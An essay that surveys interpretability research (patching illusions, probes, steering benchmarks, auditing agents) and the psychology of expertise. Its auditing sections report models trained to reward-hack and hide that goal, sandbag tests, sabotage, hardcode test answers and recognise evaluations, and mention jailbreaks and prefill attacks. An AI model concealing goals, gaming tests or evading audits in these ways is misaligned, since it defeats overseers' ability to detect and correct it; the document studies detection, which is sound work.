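Suppose neuron u is 1 when a sentence is a question and −1 when it isn't, but no later part of the network uses u. Neuron w does affect the output, but it is 0 on every ordinary input. The network therefore uses neither neuron to recognise questions. A researcher now swaps activations along v = (1/√2, 1/√2), the direction halfway between the two neurons. The base activation is (−1, 0) and the source activation is (1, 0), so the formula above gives

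h′ = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Neuron w is now 1, so the output may change just as it would if the network had mistaken the sentence for a question. The swap has activated a path that is always inactive in normal use, but the researcher might conclude that the network stores information along v about whether the sentence is a question, and uses it.

Swapping the neurons one at a time reveals the problem. Swapping u has no effect because nothing uses it, and swapping w has no effect because it is 0 in both runs. The map here is linear, so the restriction that solves the problem of lookup tables doesn't prevent the illusion.

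The paper did not settle how common such illusions are. Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger (who also co-wrote the first paper) and others replied that some good explanations also meet its definition of an illusion, so the definition is too broad. Researchers who accept this reply can still check whether an intervention has put the network into a state it never reaches on its own.

Neuroscientists have met a similar problem. Suddenly silencing a brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their ability to sing. The sudden change seems to disturb other circuits that the song depends on, so its immediate effect doesn't reliably show what the region itself does.

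### Treating the level as a hypothesis

The finch example comes from *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which argues that researchers too often assume a behaviour depends on whatever kind of object their method happened to find, such as a neuron, a feature or a circuit. The paper recommends treating the choice of object as a hypothesis and testing it at neighbouring levels.

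Someone who finds a neuron that responds to a concept should check whether the rest of the layer can do the same job without that neuron. Neuroscientists studying the prefrontal cortex found that they could still read task information from a population of neurons after excluding those that individually responded to it. Conversely, someone who finds a pattern across a whole layer should check whether a few neurons or a small circuit are enough to explain the behaviour. However, Hu and colleagues don't ask researchers to search every level.

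They also recommend looking for the level at which a description remains stable. Separately trained autoencoders may produce different individual features but much the same subspaces, which are sets of directions taken together. In that case, a claim about the subspace is safer than a claim about one feature. If an algorithm stays the same while the parts that implement it change during training, the algorithm is probably a better explanation than a list of parts.

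An experiment by Sun and Toneva shows that a broad description can be true when a more precise one is false. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list first, and two relied on counting. Sun and Toneva built 100 transformers for each algorithm and compared the transformers using the same method they used on GPT-2 and Pythia. Under this method, models that share an algorithm score close to 1. The sorting models averaged 0.43 when compared with each other, but 0.01 when compared with the counting models. "It sorts the list" can therefore be a useful and true description of several networks that sort in different ways. Sun and Toneva knew which answers were right because they wrote the algorithms, an advantage they wouldn't have with a trained language model.

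Hu and colleagues support their advice with past cases, but they don't test whether researchers who follow it reach better explanations. Still, the advice applies to the mistakes above. Splitting the entailment representation into parts showed that it encoded words, and checking neurons one at a time exposes the patching illusion. In both cases, researchers only had to look one level below their original description, which is far less work than reverse engineering the network.

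How thoroughly a description needs to be checked depends on what someone uses it to claim. If developers claim only that a model will flatter users less after a change in training, they can test its behaviour on new prompts. OpenAI seems to have dealt with GPT-4o's sycophancy this way, and Potts uses the case to argue that interpretability has so far done little for safety. If researchers claim that adding a vector makes answers more honest, they can measure how honest the answers are and compare the vector's effect with that of random vectors, without knowing what the vector represents inside the network.

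Researchers who can change a model's answers by adding a vector need a lower-level check if they claim that the network stores honesty along that vector, or that it uses the vector to determine whether to lie. The vector might instead combine several features, or activate a path that the network doesn't normally use. This matters if they want to use the vector as a lie detector, since adding it can change the model's answers even if it doesn't reveal when the model lies without intervention. A good check would test the vector on unfamiliar kinds of lies, compare the results with those from a random network, and swap the vector's parts separately.

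## Which kind of understanding does better in tests?

Researchers can compare levels of description by testing methods that work at different levels on the same task. Prompting requires only the model's behaviour, probes and steering vectors use patterns across a whole layer, and sparse autoencoders break those patterns into individual features. The best-known comparisons include no method that traces circuits, so they are better evidence about ways of looking inside a model than about mechanistic understanding.

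### Detecting a property that researchers can name

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 sets of texts, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They trained some probes on a model's raw activations and others on 16 or 128 features from a sparse autoencoder. They expected the features to help most when good training data were scarce, because a probe trained on concepts should be less likely to learn a false pattern than one trained on thousands of raw numbers.

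Kantamneni and colleagues scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random text with the property above a random text without it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers who try dozens of autoencoders and report the best test score will find some that score well by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the most promising method on one part of the data and tested it on another. They then checked whether the results were better when autoencoder probes were among the options.

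Adding autoencoder probes to the options didn't help. With plenty of balanced data, the imaginary user picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than without that option. They also brought no meaningful gain when examples were few, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some training labels were wrong.

They also often did worse than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data. One task was to recognise English sentences containing the phrase "living room". A feature labelled as mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on this task, but when the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase. Someone who trusted the label would have expected the feature to work in both languages.

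In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study of harmful intent that tested probes harder on unfamiliar data. They trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then tested them on new requests with new jailbreaks and on requests that only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. An ordinary probe had an AUC above 0.999 on the new data. A probe that used about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on the new data. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

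Part of the problem was that autoencoders discard information. When Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its AUC fell by about 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.04 to 0.05 on the new data. They also came to doubt their prediction. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder might not beat an ordinary probe.

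The autoencoder still helped Smith and colleagues train the ordinary probe. They noticed that a feature for question marks separated their two sets of requests very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other accidental differences before training the probes. Otherwise, the ordinary probe might have learned to detect punctuation. They doubt they would have noticed the problem with ordinary probes alone unless they had read the data.

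Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods can reveal such flaws too. Using an autoencoder feature for punctuation, they discovered that in a set of human and AI-written texts, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They could have reached the same conclusion by running an ordinary probe on millions of words and looking at where it was most active.

Their early results had also favoured autoencoders. When they let autoencoder probes use the whole text rather than only its last token, the share of datasets on which these probes beat ordinary ones rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes were still using only the last token. Once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%. Subhash and Josh say that promising results repeatedly disappeared during the project when they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

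So a direction across the whole layer is usually the better detector of a property that researchers can define and collect examples of. This is evidence against the claim that people need a detailed account of a model's features to detect one property in it. But a probe with an AUC of 0.999 doesn't show how the model recognises a harmful request or what the model does next.

### Changing what a model writes

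*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering. It used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each of four layers across two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 example answers that included the concept, and the researchers collected another 72 that didn't. In the steering test, each method had to make Gemma include the concept in its answers to unrelated instructions.

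A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which a low grade reduces more than it would an ordinary average. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. If any grade is 0, the overall score is 0, so a model that ignores the instruction and writes only about the bridge gets no credit.

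| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
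| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Prompting scored much higher than the internal methods in the steering test. A language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request. Prompting scored about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.07 on the larger one, while the internal methods barely improved or got worse with the larger model.

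The probe was among the best detectors but almost the worst at steering. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. So a researcher who can detect a concept in a model's activations may still not know how to change the model's use of it.

The detection results are less informative because a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. Wu and colleagues included some texts that used related words in other senses, but vocabulary was evidently enough for most cases.

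Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark underrated autoencoders because many features had poor labels. They relabelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites whose users tag their posts by topic. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active mainly in posts with that tag. They kept the 50 best matches for each site and used them to steer the larger Gemma model. On several sites, the features did about as well as LoRA had done in AxBench, but worse than prompting.

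This is good evidence that some features have the effects their labels suggest. But Jørgensen and Hansen started with the features that best matched some topic, and someone with a particular concept in mind may find no feature that matches it well. The comparison with LoRA also favors the features, because they used LoRA's published score for other concepts. Their own topics were probably easier, since prompting did better on them than it had in AxBench.

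They also point out that developers train these models to follow instructions, which gives prompting an advantage. AxBench tests changes that any user could request in a sentence. Prompting is less useful for reducing a model's suspicion that it is being tested, since telling the model that it isn't being tested might make it more suspicious. Anthropic's steering vectors were useful for this.

Steering vectors are also unreliable in ways that an average can hide. An average score of 0.24 could mean that every answer was poor, or that 16% of answers scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0, and the difference matters to someone choosing a safeguard. In AxBench, steering with the difference between average activations scored 0.32 at one layer of the larger model and 0.16 at another. Jørgensen and Hansen's results varied between websites. With every method Wu and colleagues used to steer the model,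 stronger steering made it follow instructions less well. Researchers who use a vector on a new kind of input therefore need to test it there, even if they computed it correctly and it worked elsewhere.

### Finding a behaviour that somebody has hidden

Researchers who audit a model for hidden behaviour don't know in advance which property to look for. In the 2025 hidden-goal exercise mentioned earlier, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores in ways its developers did not intend (reward hacking) and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that looked for the objective found it.

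That result shows that people can find a hidden objective without a complete account of a model, but not which kind of understanding they needed, because some investigators could search the training documents, as Google DeepMind pointed out. In another 2025 game, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, black-box access (exchanging text with a model without looking inside it) was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

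People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers have therefore begun to use AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent, which held hundreds of conversations with each model, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools by having an agent use them to look for behaviours planted in a model. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For each behaviour, they trained some versions on conversations that demonstrated it and others on invented documents that described it. They also trained every version not to confess, using one of two methods, which made 56 models. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most runs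 it had one other tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses at the behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were black-box methods in which another language model wrote many varied prompts.

- In text completion, the model continues a piece of plain text instead of answering as an assistant. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs.
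- In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. The agent succeeded in 53.2% of runs.
- With prefill attacks, the agent succeeded in 51.6% of runs.

One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. No tool that looked inside the model helped the agent find it. But when the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they were from Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs on the versions with the weaker training against confession.

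The five tools that used the model's activations helped on some models and hurt on others. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points. A steering vector for honesty did worst, with a 22.3% success rate across all the models. Models steered with it often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

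Autoencoders were particularly disappointing, because Peng and colleagues had argued that their strength is discovering unknown concepts. Autoencoders gave the agent little benefit on any type of model. They did help it find one model's hostility to AI regulation, in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1, but it succeeded in 15 runs with automatic prefilling and in 15 with text completion.

The internal evidence may have been there despite the weak results. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to particular tests. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A person with a better idea of what such features might mean could have recognized the cheating from the same evidence.

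The strong results for text completion need a qualification similar to the one about Marks's game. The tool worked best on models trained on documents, probably because those models could reproduce something like the documents. With it, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on these models. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool raised the agent's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. A harmful aim that arises in ordinary training, and that no document describes, may be closer to this harder case.

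However, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training leaves clear traces in a model's activations. They cite a 2025 study by Julian Minder and others in which an agent compared activations before and after such training, and inferred what the training was about much more accurately than agents that used only prompts. An auditor could make the same comparison with a real model only if its developers had kept an earlier version, and the difference might be harder to interpret if the behaviour had developed gradually.

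Auditors can already handle easier cases. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave five models to a person working with an auditing agent. Three of the models had been trained to sabotage Anthropic, but not to hide it. The pair identified all three and accused neither of the two harmless models. This is encouraging, but only for detecting open sabotage.

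### Translating activations into words

Two of the tools in AuditBench turn activations directly into text. The older one is the *logit lens*. A language model's last step multiplies its final activations by a matrix to score every possible next token. With the logit lens, researchers apply the same matrix to activations from an earlier layer to see which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. On a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, a middle layer might favour "Texas".

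An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For example, someone can ask it what the activations at a given word represent and get a sentence in reply. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each model on 50 general prompts and asked the oracle about every token five times. The raw answers were too long and noisy for the agent, so the researchers filtered them in several stages. After filtering, the oracle was one of the two best internal tools, while the logit lens helped little. With the oracle, the agent did better than with chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours, and it found the hostility to regulation in 14 of 16 runs.

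These methods let people who have never studied a circuit use internal evidence, but a fluent description can be false. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, yet its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". They could see the mistake because they had labelled place names to compare it with, whereas someone who asks an oracle about a model's secret plans has no labelled answers to check against.

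An oracle can also be right without revealing anything about the model's reasoning. If a user writes about an election, an oracle that reports "politics" may only be repeating the subject of the text. A fair test would compare the oracle with a language model that reads the same text without access to the activations. The oracle's description is more informative if it predicts something the other model can't, such as how the answer will change when researchers remove part of the activation.

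### What a tool's score leaves out

Most of these tests measure how well a tool works when somebody else has decided how to use it. The AuditBench agent had to decide for itself, and it often chose badly. When it had text completion without automatic prompts, it never used the tool in two-thirds of runs, and its overall success rate was no better than with chat alone. When another model wrote the prompts, the success rate was 58%. That improvement was larger than the overall gain from any internal tool. How an investigator uses evidence, which a probe's AUC doesn't measure, can therefore matter more than whether the evidence comes from inside the model.

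The tests also cover the four abilities unevenly. AxBench measures one kind of intervention, and the audits measure whether an investigator can name a behaviour. None of them tests whether people can judge a flawed claim about a model, and few test whether an explanation predicts what will happen in untried conditions. The AuditBench agent could succeed by guessing that a model opposed AI regulation, without being able to say when the opposition would appear, and it could make nine wrong guesses without penalty.

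Google DeepMind recommends testing understanding with predictions. A researcher who thinks she knows why a model deceives people could predict the smallest prompt change that would stop it, or write an input that should fool the model if she is right. Someone who thinks a single direction determines whether a model refuses harmful requests can predict that it will comply when researchers remove that direction. The prompt experiments on Gemini's resistance to shutdown tested one team's explanation in this way, but they didn't compare people with different kinds of knowledge.

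### A direct test of the need for detail

Barez and colleagues list when mechanistic understanding is necessary as one of the field's open problems. A randomised experiment on people could address this question more directly than further contests between tools.

The organisers would recruit people who can program and know how networks learn but have not done interpretability research, and randomly assign them to one of three courses of equal length. One group would trace circuits in small models, another would practise with probes and steering vectors, and the third would study models only through prompts and training data. A separate team would prepare the test models, so that nobody could design a course around the answers. Some models would have planted behaviours, some would have odd behaviours that arose in ordinary training, and some would have neither.

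Half the people in each group would also receive a report by experts on the relevant circuits. This would test whether each researcher needs first-hand knowledge of the details or only needs somebody in the field to supply them. Everyone would have the same amount of time and computing power.

Suppose one model writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Participants could experiment with it for a day, but only with prompts that state the year in ordinary digits. They would then give the probability of insecure code when the prompt writes the year as MMXXIV, mentions an event from 2024 without giving the date, or gives the year as 2025. The organisers could score each answer as (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the model writes insecure code and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% would score 0.01 if the model writes insecure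 code and 0.81 if it doesn't, so this method heavily penalises false confidence.

Other tasks would test the remaining abilities. Participants would choose which of several interventions would remove the behaviour without doing other damage, and the organisers would try them all. Participants would also predict the effect of swapping activations between two inputs. Finally, they would read short research reports, some with a deliberate flaw such as a missing comparison with a random direction, and say which conclusions they trusted. The organisers would publish a separate score for each ability, because people who had traced circuits would already have practised something very close to the swapping task.

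The claims about necessity predict different results, provided the organisers decide in advance what counts as good enough.

| Who reaches the standard | Claim that the result supports |
|---|---|
| Only people who traced circuits, even when others have the experts' report | First-hand detail is necessary |
| People from every group who have the report, and nobody without it | Shared detail is necessary |
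| People from every group, with or without the report, but those with more detail do better | Detail is a help but not necessary |

The experiment could more easily show that detailed mechanistic understanding is unnecessary than that it is necessary. If several people who had studied only the models' behaviour predicted it well on repeated tests, they would show that such predictions don't require first-hand knowledge of the mechanisms. If they all failed, a longer course or a better behavioural method might still have worked. This kind of experiment also can't test whether a complete mechanistic account is needed until someone has one to give participants.

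The organisers would also have to check where each group's methods came from. If the third group used a prompting technique that came from studying circuits, the group's success would not show that the field could have done without such studies.

The main practical obstacle is recruiting enough people. If 50% of one group and 70% of another reached the standard, the organisers would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could reduce that number by testing everyone on many models. They could also run a cheap pilot with AI agents, giving some a circuit report and others only the model's answers. The pilot would provide evidence about the value of the report, but not about what a person learns by tracing a circuit.

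## How researchers learn to judge systems they cannot see into

Psychologists have compared people who learned how a system works with people who learned only how to use it or recognise its faults. The systems were control panels and diseases, so the results apply to neural networks only by analogy. The experimenters could also teach a correct mechanism, which researchers rarely have for a large network. But these experiments tested people directly, whereas most comparisons in interpretability test tools.

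### Operating a device with and without a diagram

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, taught 40 people to use a panel of switches, buttons and lights to make one light flash. Half of them first learned what was supposedly inside. They were told that the panel fired the phasers, or energy weapons, of the starship Enterprise, and a diagram showed power flowing through a booster into two accumulators, either of which could supply the phasers. The other half learned nothing about the inside. Everyone was then trained in the same ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions, and tested that day and a week later.

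In a second experiment, ten people had to discover the procedures for themselves, and only five of them had the diagram.

| Measure | With the diagram | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct responses across all tests | 80% | 67% |
| Use of available shortcuts after a week | 48% | 16% |
| Actions per malfunction in the second experiment, first run | 9.2 | 23.1 |
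| Actions per malfunction in the second experiment, final run | About 8 | About 8 |

The diagram helped people find shortcuts. The training had taught everyone that if the booster's light stayed off, they should still set the remaining switches and press the firing button before reporting a fault. But with the light off, no power could reach either accumulator, so anyone who knew the layout could report the fault at once. People with the diagram were much more likely to notice that the extra steps were pointless.

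But people spent an average of 19 minutes learning the diagram, which saved them about 13 minutes of training. In the second experiment, people without the diagram eventually used about as few actions as the others. They did this by trial and error, and three of the five had not met the researchers' standard for steady performance when their time ran out. So the diagram was very useful for this task, but people could learn the procedures without it.

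Trial and error is a poor way to learn about a language model's rare failures, because nobody can try every input and some failures would do serious harm even if they happened only once. It is more sensible for a panel with a few switches and harmless faults.

The diagram also led people to mistakenly conclude more often that the device could not work and give up without pressing the firing button. This accounted for 28% of their errors, compared with 5% for people without the diagram. In another malfunction, the lights showed that the main accumulator was working, so the phasers themselves had to be broken. Most people in both groups tried the second accumulator anyway. Those with the diagram had enough information to infer that this was useless, but most of them didn't.

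Kieras and Bovair concluded that knowledge of a mechanism helps only if people can use it to work out what to do, and that this knowledge can be quite superficial. Their diagram showed how the device's components were connected but did not explain how an accumulator stores energy. Kieras also found in a follow-up, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, that the device's overall function and the principles behind it were not important.

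A researcher who wants to change a model's behaviour may similarly benefit more from a rough map of which features affect which than from exact weights or a general statement of what the network does. This fits the view that people should look for only as much detail as their task requires. However, someone who investigates an unfamiliar model has to guess which details will help, while Kieras and Bovair knew because they had designed the task.

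### Learning diseases through their causes

Medical students have to learn both how diseases work and how to recognise them. In *The value of basic science in clinical diagnosis*, Woods, Brooks and Norman (2005) taught 36 undergraduates about four disorders of the nerves and muscles. One group learned why each disorder causes its symptoms, and the other learned how likely each symptom was. Both groups diagnosed cases equally well straight afterwards. A week later, the students who had learned causes still diagnosed 52% of cases correctly, but the other group's accuracy had fallen to 43%.

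The researchers suggest that knowing what causes symptoms helps students recall or reconstruct them. For instance, a student who remembers that a disease destroys the nerves controlling a muscle can work out that the muscle will weaken and waste away, whereas a student who forgets a list of probabilities has no way to reconstruct it.

*The Value of Basic Science in Clinical Diagnosis*, by Woods, Neville and colleagues, extended the research to medical students and rheumatic disorders. Lisk, Agur and Woods (2016), in *Exploring cognitive integration of basic science and its effect on diagnostic reasoning*, then taught two groups of massage therapy students about four easily confused conditions of the hand. Both groups learned, for example, that Dupuytren's contracture bends the fingers without causing numbness. Only one group learned that this happens because bands of tissue in the palm shorten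 while the nerves remain unaffected. The other spent that time learning who gets each condition and how doctors treat it.

The students who learned causes diagnosed 73% of cases correctly on the first day and 65% a week later, compared with 58% and 46% for the others. Some of this gap may have existed beforehand, because the first group also scored higher on a short test before the lesson (48% to 39%). That earlier difference was small enough to be chance, but with only 43 students in the analysis, it is a reason for caution.

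After a week, the two groups no longer differed reliably in how many symptoms they could pick out from a list, but the students who had learned causes were still better at diagnosis. Lisk and colleagues also asked students to justify a diagnosis they knew to be correct. Those who had learned causes tended to mention a symptom that distinguished the condition from the other three, along with something incorrect, while the others tended to mention a symptom that several of the conditions shared. Learning the mechanism seems to have taught students which evidence mattered. Researchers need the same skill to notice that a steering result fits two explanations equally well.

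Teachers also have to connect the mechanism to what students will see. *The effects of procedural and conceptual knowledge on visual learning* describes experiments by Baghdady and colleagues on dental radiology students. Students who learned what caused the abnormalities in an image did better than those who learned a list of features, even when the list came with a systematic procedure for examining images. But learning the biology helped less when it was taught separately from the features. By analogy, a course on circuits might not improve someone's judgement about deception much unless it connected those circuits to behaviour.

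Students do not need to learn causes to do better than chance. In Lisk and colleagues' study, students who had learned no causes scored 46% after a week, when guessing among the four conditions would have given them 25%. Changing how students use what they know can help too. *What We Do and Do Not Know about Teaching Medical Image Interpretation* reports that the systematic procedure harmed diagnosis less when students gave a diagnosis before adding up the features.

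### How doctors compress what they once learned

Experienced doctors rarely mention physiology when they diagnose an ordinary case. Henny Boshuizen and Henk Schmidt attribute this to *knowledge encapsulation*, in which repeated use bundles detailed knowledge into a few clinical concepts.

A student might reason that a weak heart pumps too little blood, that pressure then builds up in the vessels of the lungs, and that fluid leaks out and makes the patient breathless. After seeing many such patients, a doctor can go straight from breathlessness and swollen ankles to "heart failure". The concept stands for the whole chain of causes. On this theory, the doctor can still go back through the chain when a patient's symptoms don't fit. Lisk and colleagues cite a study of complex kidney cases in which experienced doctors made better diagnoses than junior ones and used more causal explanations.

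Vimla Patel, who studies medical reasoning, has defended a rival view, that doctors keep scientific and clinical knowledge largely separate and diagnose mostly without the science. Researchers can't easily decide between the two theories by asking doctors to think aloud, because a doctor's knowledge of physiology might have organised her memory of symptoms even if she never mentions it.

Even if encapsulation correctly describes how doctors think, it doesn't prove that they had to learn the detail first. Nearly all doctors study physiology, so there is no comparable group of experts who skipped it.

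Interpretability has the same problem. Nanda and his colleagues had worked on circuits and sparse autoencoders for years before they came to favour simpler methods. When one of them suspects that a steering vector has damaged a model's reasoning, the suspicion may come from what they learned in that earlier work. A newcomer who copied the methods without this background might make worse decisions or do just as well. The team's success is weak evidence about whether the background is needed, because we can't observe how its members would have done without it.

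### How people overrate their explanations

People are also poor judges of whether they understand a mechanism. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes how Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account and rated themselves again.

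People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items, which Rozenblit and Keil called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. A later estimate from the original data found a drop of about half a standard deviation. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Mills and Keil (2004) likewise report in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* that adults assess their knowledge of procedures and facts much more accurately than their knowledge of mechanisms.

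People may mistake knowing how to use something for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works but only wants to know how to connect a phone. Interpretability researchers could make the same mistake. Someone who knows that a language model completes "Mr D" by copying may feel she understands the process until she has to explain how the model finds the right earlier token.

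Education does not remove the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite a finding that graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree subject, but not how well they understood everyday devices. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that the illusion may affect scientists too. Tracing circuits could therefore give researchers better knowledge but also too much confidence in how far it extends. Experts took years to notice the V shape in the cat and car neuron.

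An obvious remedy is to write out each step of an explanation before testing it. This might expose particular gaps. Struggling with one explanation also seems to make people more modest in general. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people who tried to explain how a zipper works then claimed to know less about how snow forms. A researcher who fails to explain one circuit may become more careful about everything else, but she could also begin to doubt things she does understand.

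### Regular cues and prompt feedback

Nurses in neonatal intensive care can sometimes tell that a baby is developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests detect it. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe nurses who at first couldn't explain how they knew. Researchers went through particular incidents with them and identified the signs they were using. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The nurses had apparently learned these signs from experience rather than from an account of the mechanism.

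Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, and Gary Klein had studied experts such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about intuition but largely agreed that it can be trusted only when two conditions hold.

- The situation must provide regular cues to what is happening or what will happen next.
- The person must have had enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is quick and clear.

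Stock pickers fail the first condition, because any public sign that a share will rise should already have affected its price. Even an experienced firefighter may fail the second condition in an unfamiliar kind of building. Neither condition requires understanding the underlying mechanism, though knowing it can help people find cues or recognise when the cues no longer apply.

Some work on circuits meets both conditions. A researcher might predict that ablating a certain attention head will stop a model from repeating names, and find out within minutes whether she was right, which is faster feedback than most doctors get. The weights stay the same, so she can repeat the experiment exactly and try hundreds of variations.

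However, the feedback can be wrong. Self-repair may hide the importance of a head she has ablated. A patching experiment can change the output through a path the model doesn't normally use, so she gets the result she expected for the wrong reason. Kahneman and Klein use Robin Hogarth's term *wicked environments* for situations like this, in which experience teaches people the wrong lessons. In Hogarth's example, an early twentieth-century doctor often had a feeling that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which infected them and made his predictions come true.

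Researchers who study circuits can get more reliable feedback by practising on networks where they already know the answer, such as transformers built from known programs with Tracr or networks with random weights. But skill on small, artificial networks may not carry over to a commercial language model.

Someone who studies behaviour can get feedback even faster, by sending a prompt and reading the answer. The researchers who predicted GPT-4's mistakes in counting letters, for instance, could test their prediction as often as they liked. The cues for common behaviour are also often regular enough to learn from, so a person who spends months talking to one model can probably find out a lot about when it flatters users or loses track of a long argument.

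Behavioural tests become much less informative if the model recognises them. Being tested affected how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved, so someone could easily have trusted its test results too much. Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it was being tested, which gave researchers a way to notice the problem, but it would be harder to learn from a model that recognised tests without saying so.

Neither kind of work currently provides much feedback on whether a capable model is hiding its aims, the question that worries safety researchers most. Researchers have no large set of cases in which a model's aims arose naturally and they later learned whether it was hiding them. When researchers plant an aim in a model themselves, they know the right answer, but a planted aim may leave different traces from one that arose naturally.

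People who are skilled at one task also tend to trust themselves on neighbouring tasks, where they may be much less skilled. Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness *fractionated expertise*. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, a researcher who is excellent at finding the circuit that closes a quotation mark may have no special ability to tell whether a model is lying, and someone who can reliably predict a chatbot's tone may be no better than a novice at predicting sabotage.

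Researchers' confidence is a poor guide to where their judgment stops being reliable, because it depends more on whether the evidence fits together than on whether the evidence is good. A circuit diagram with a sensible label on every part can be very convincing even if half the labels are wrong.

When cues are weak, a formula is often more accurate than a person's judgement. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with those of statistical or other mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Much of the rules' advantage came from consistency, since people may judge the same case differently the second time. This supports using probes to look for faint signs of a known problem instead of trusting a researcher's impression of a transcript.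 But a formula still needs examples with correct answers, which researchers don't have for deception that arises naturally.

### Learning the language without the practice

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, has studied physicists who work on gravitational waves since the 1970s without doing their research. In a test reported in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same technical questions in writing. Nine other researchers in the field read both sets of answers and tried to pick out the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and two chose Collins.

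Collins calls this ability *interactional expertise*, fluency in the language of a specialist field without the ability to do the work. He and his colleagues similarly found that colour-blind people could often pass in writing as people with normal colour vision. People without perfect pitch did much worse at passing as people who have it. Colour-blind people have spent their lives listening to others talk about colour, but few people grow up surrounded by talk of perfect pitch.

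These experiments are a serious challenge to the claim that every ability requires first-hand knowledge of the details. A manager, journalist or regulator who spent years talking to circuit researchers might learn to ask whether an ablation had accounted for self-repair, or why a paper did not compare its steering vector with a random one. She could perhaps judge other people's claims about a model well without having traced a circuit herself.

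They challenge the claim about shared detail much less. Collins learned the language of gravitational-wave physics from people who built detectors and analysed the data, and without their work he would have had no expert conversations to learn from. Someone who talks to interpretability researchers also depends on the detail those researchers have worked out.

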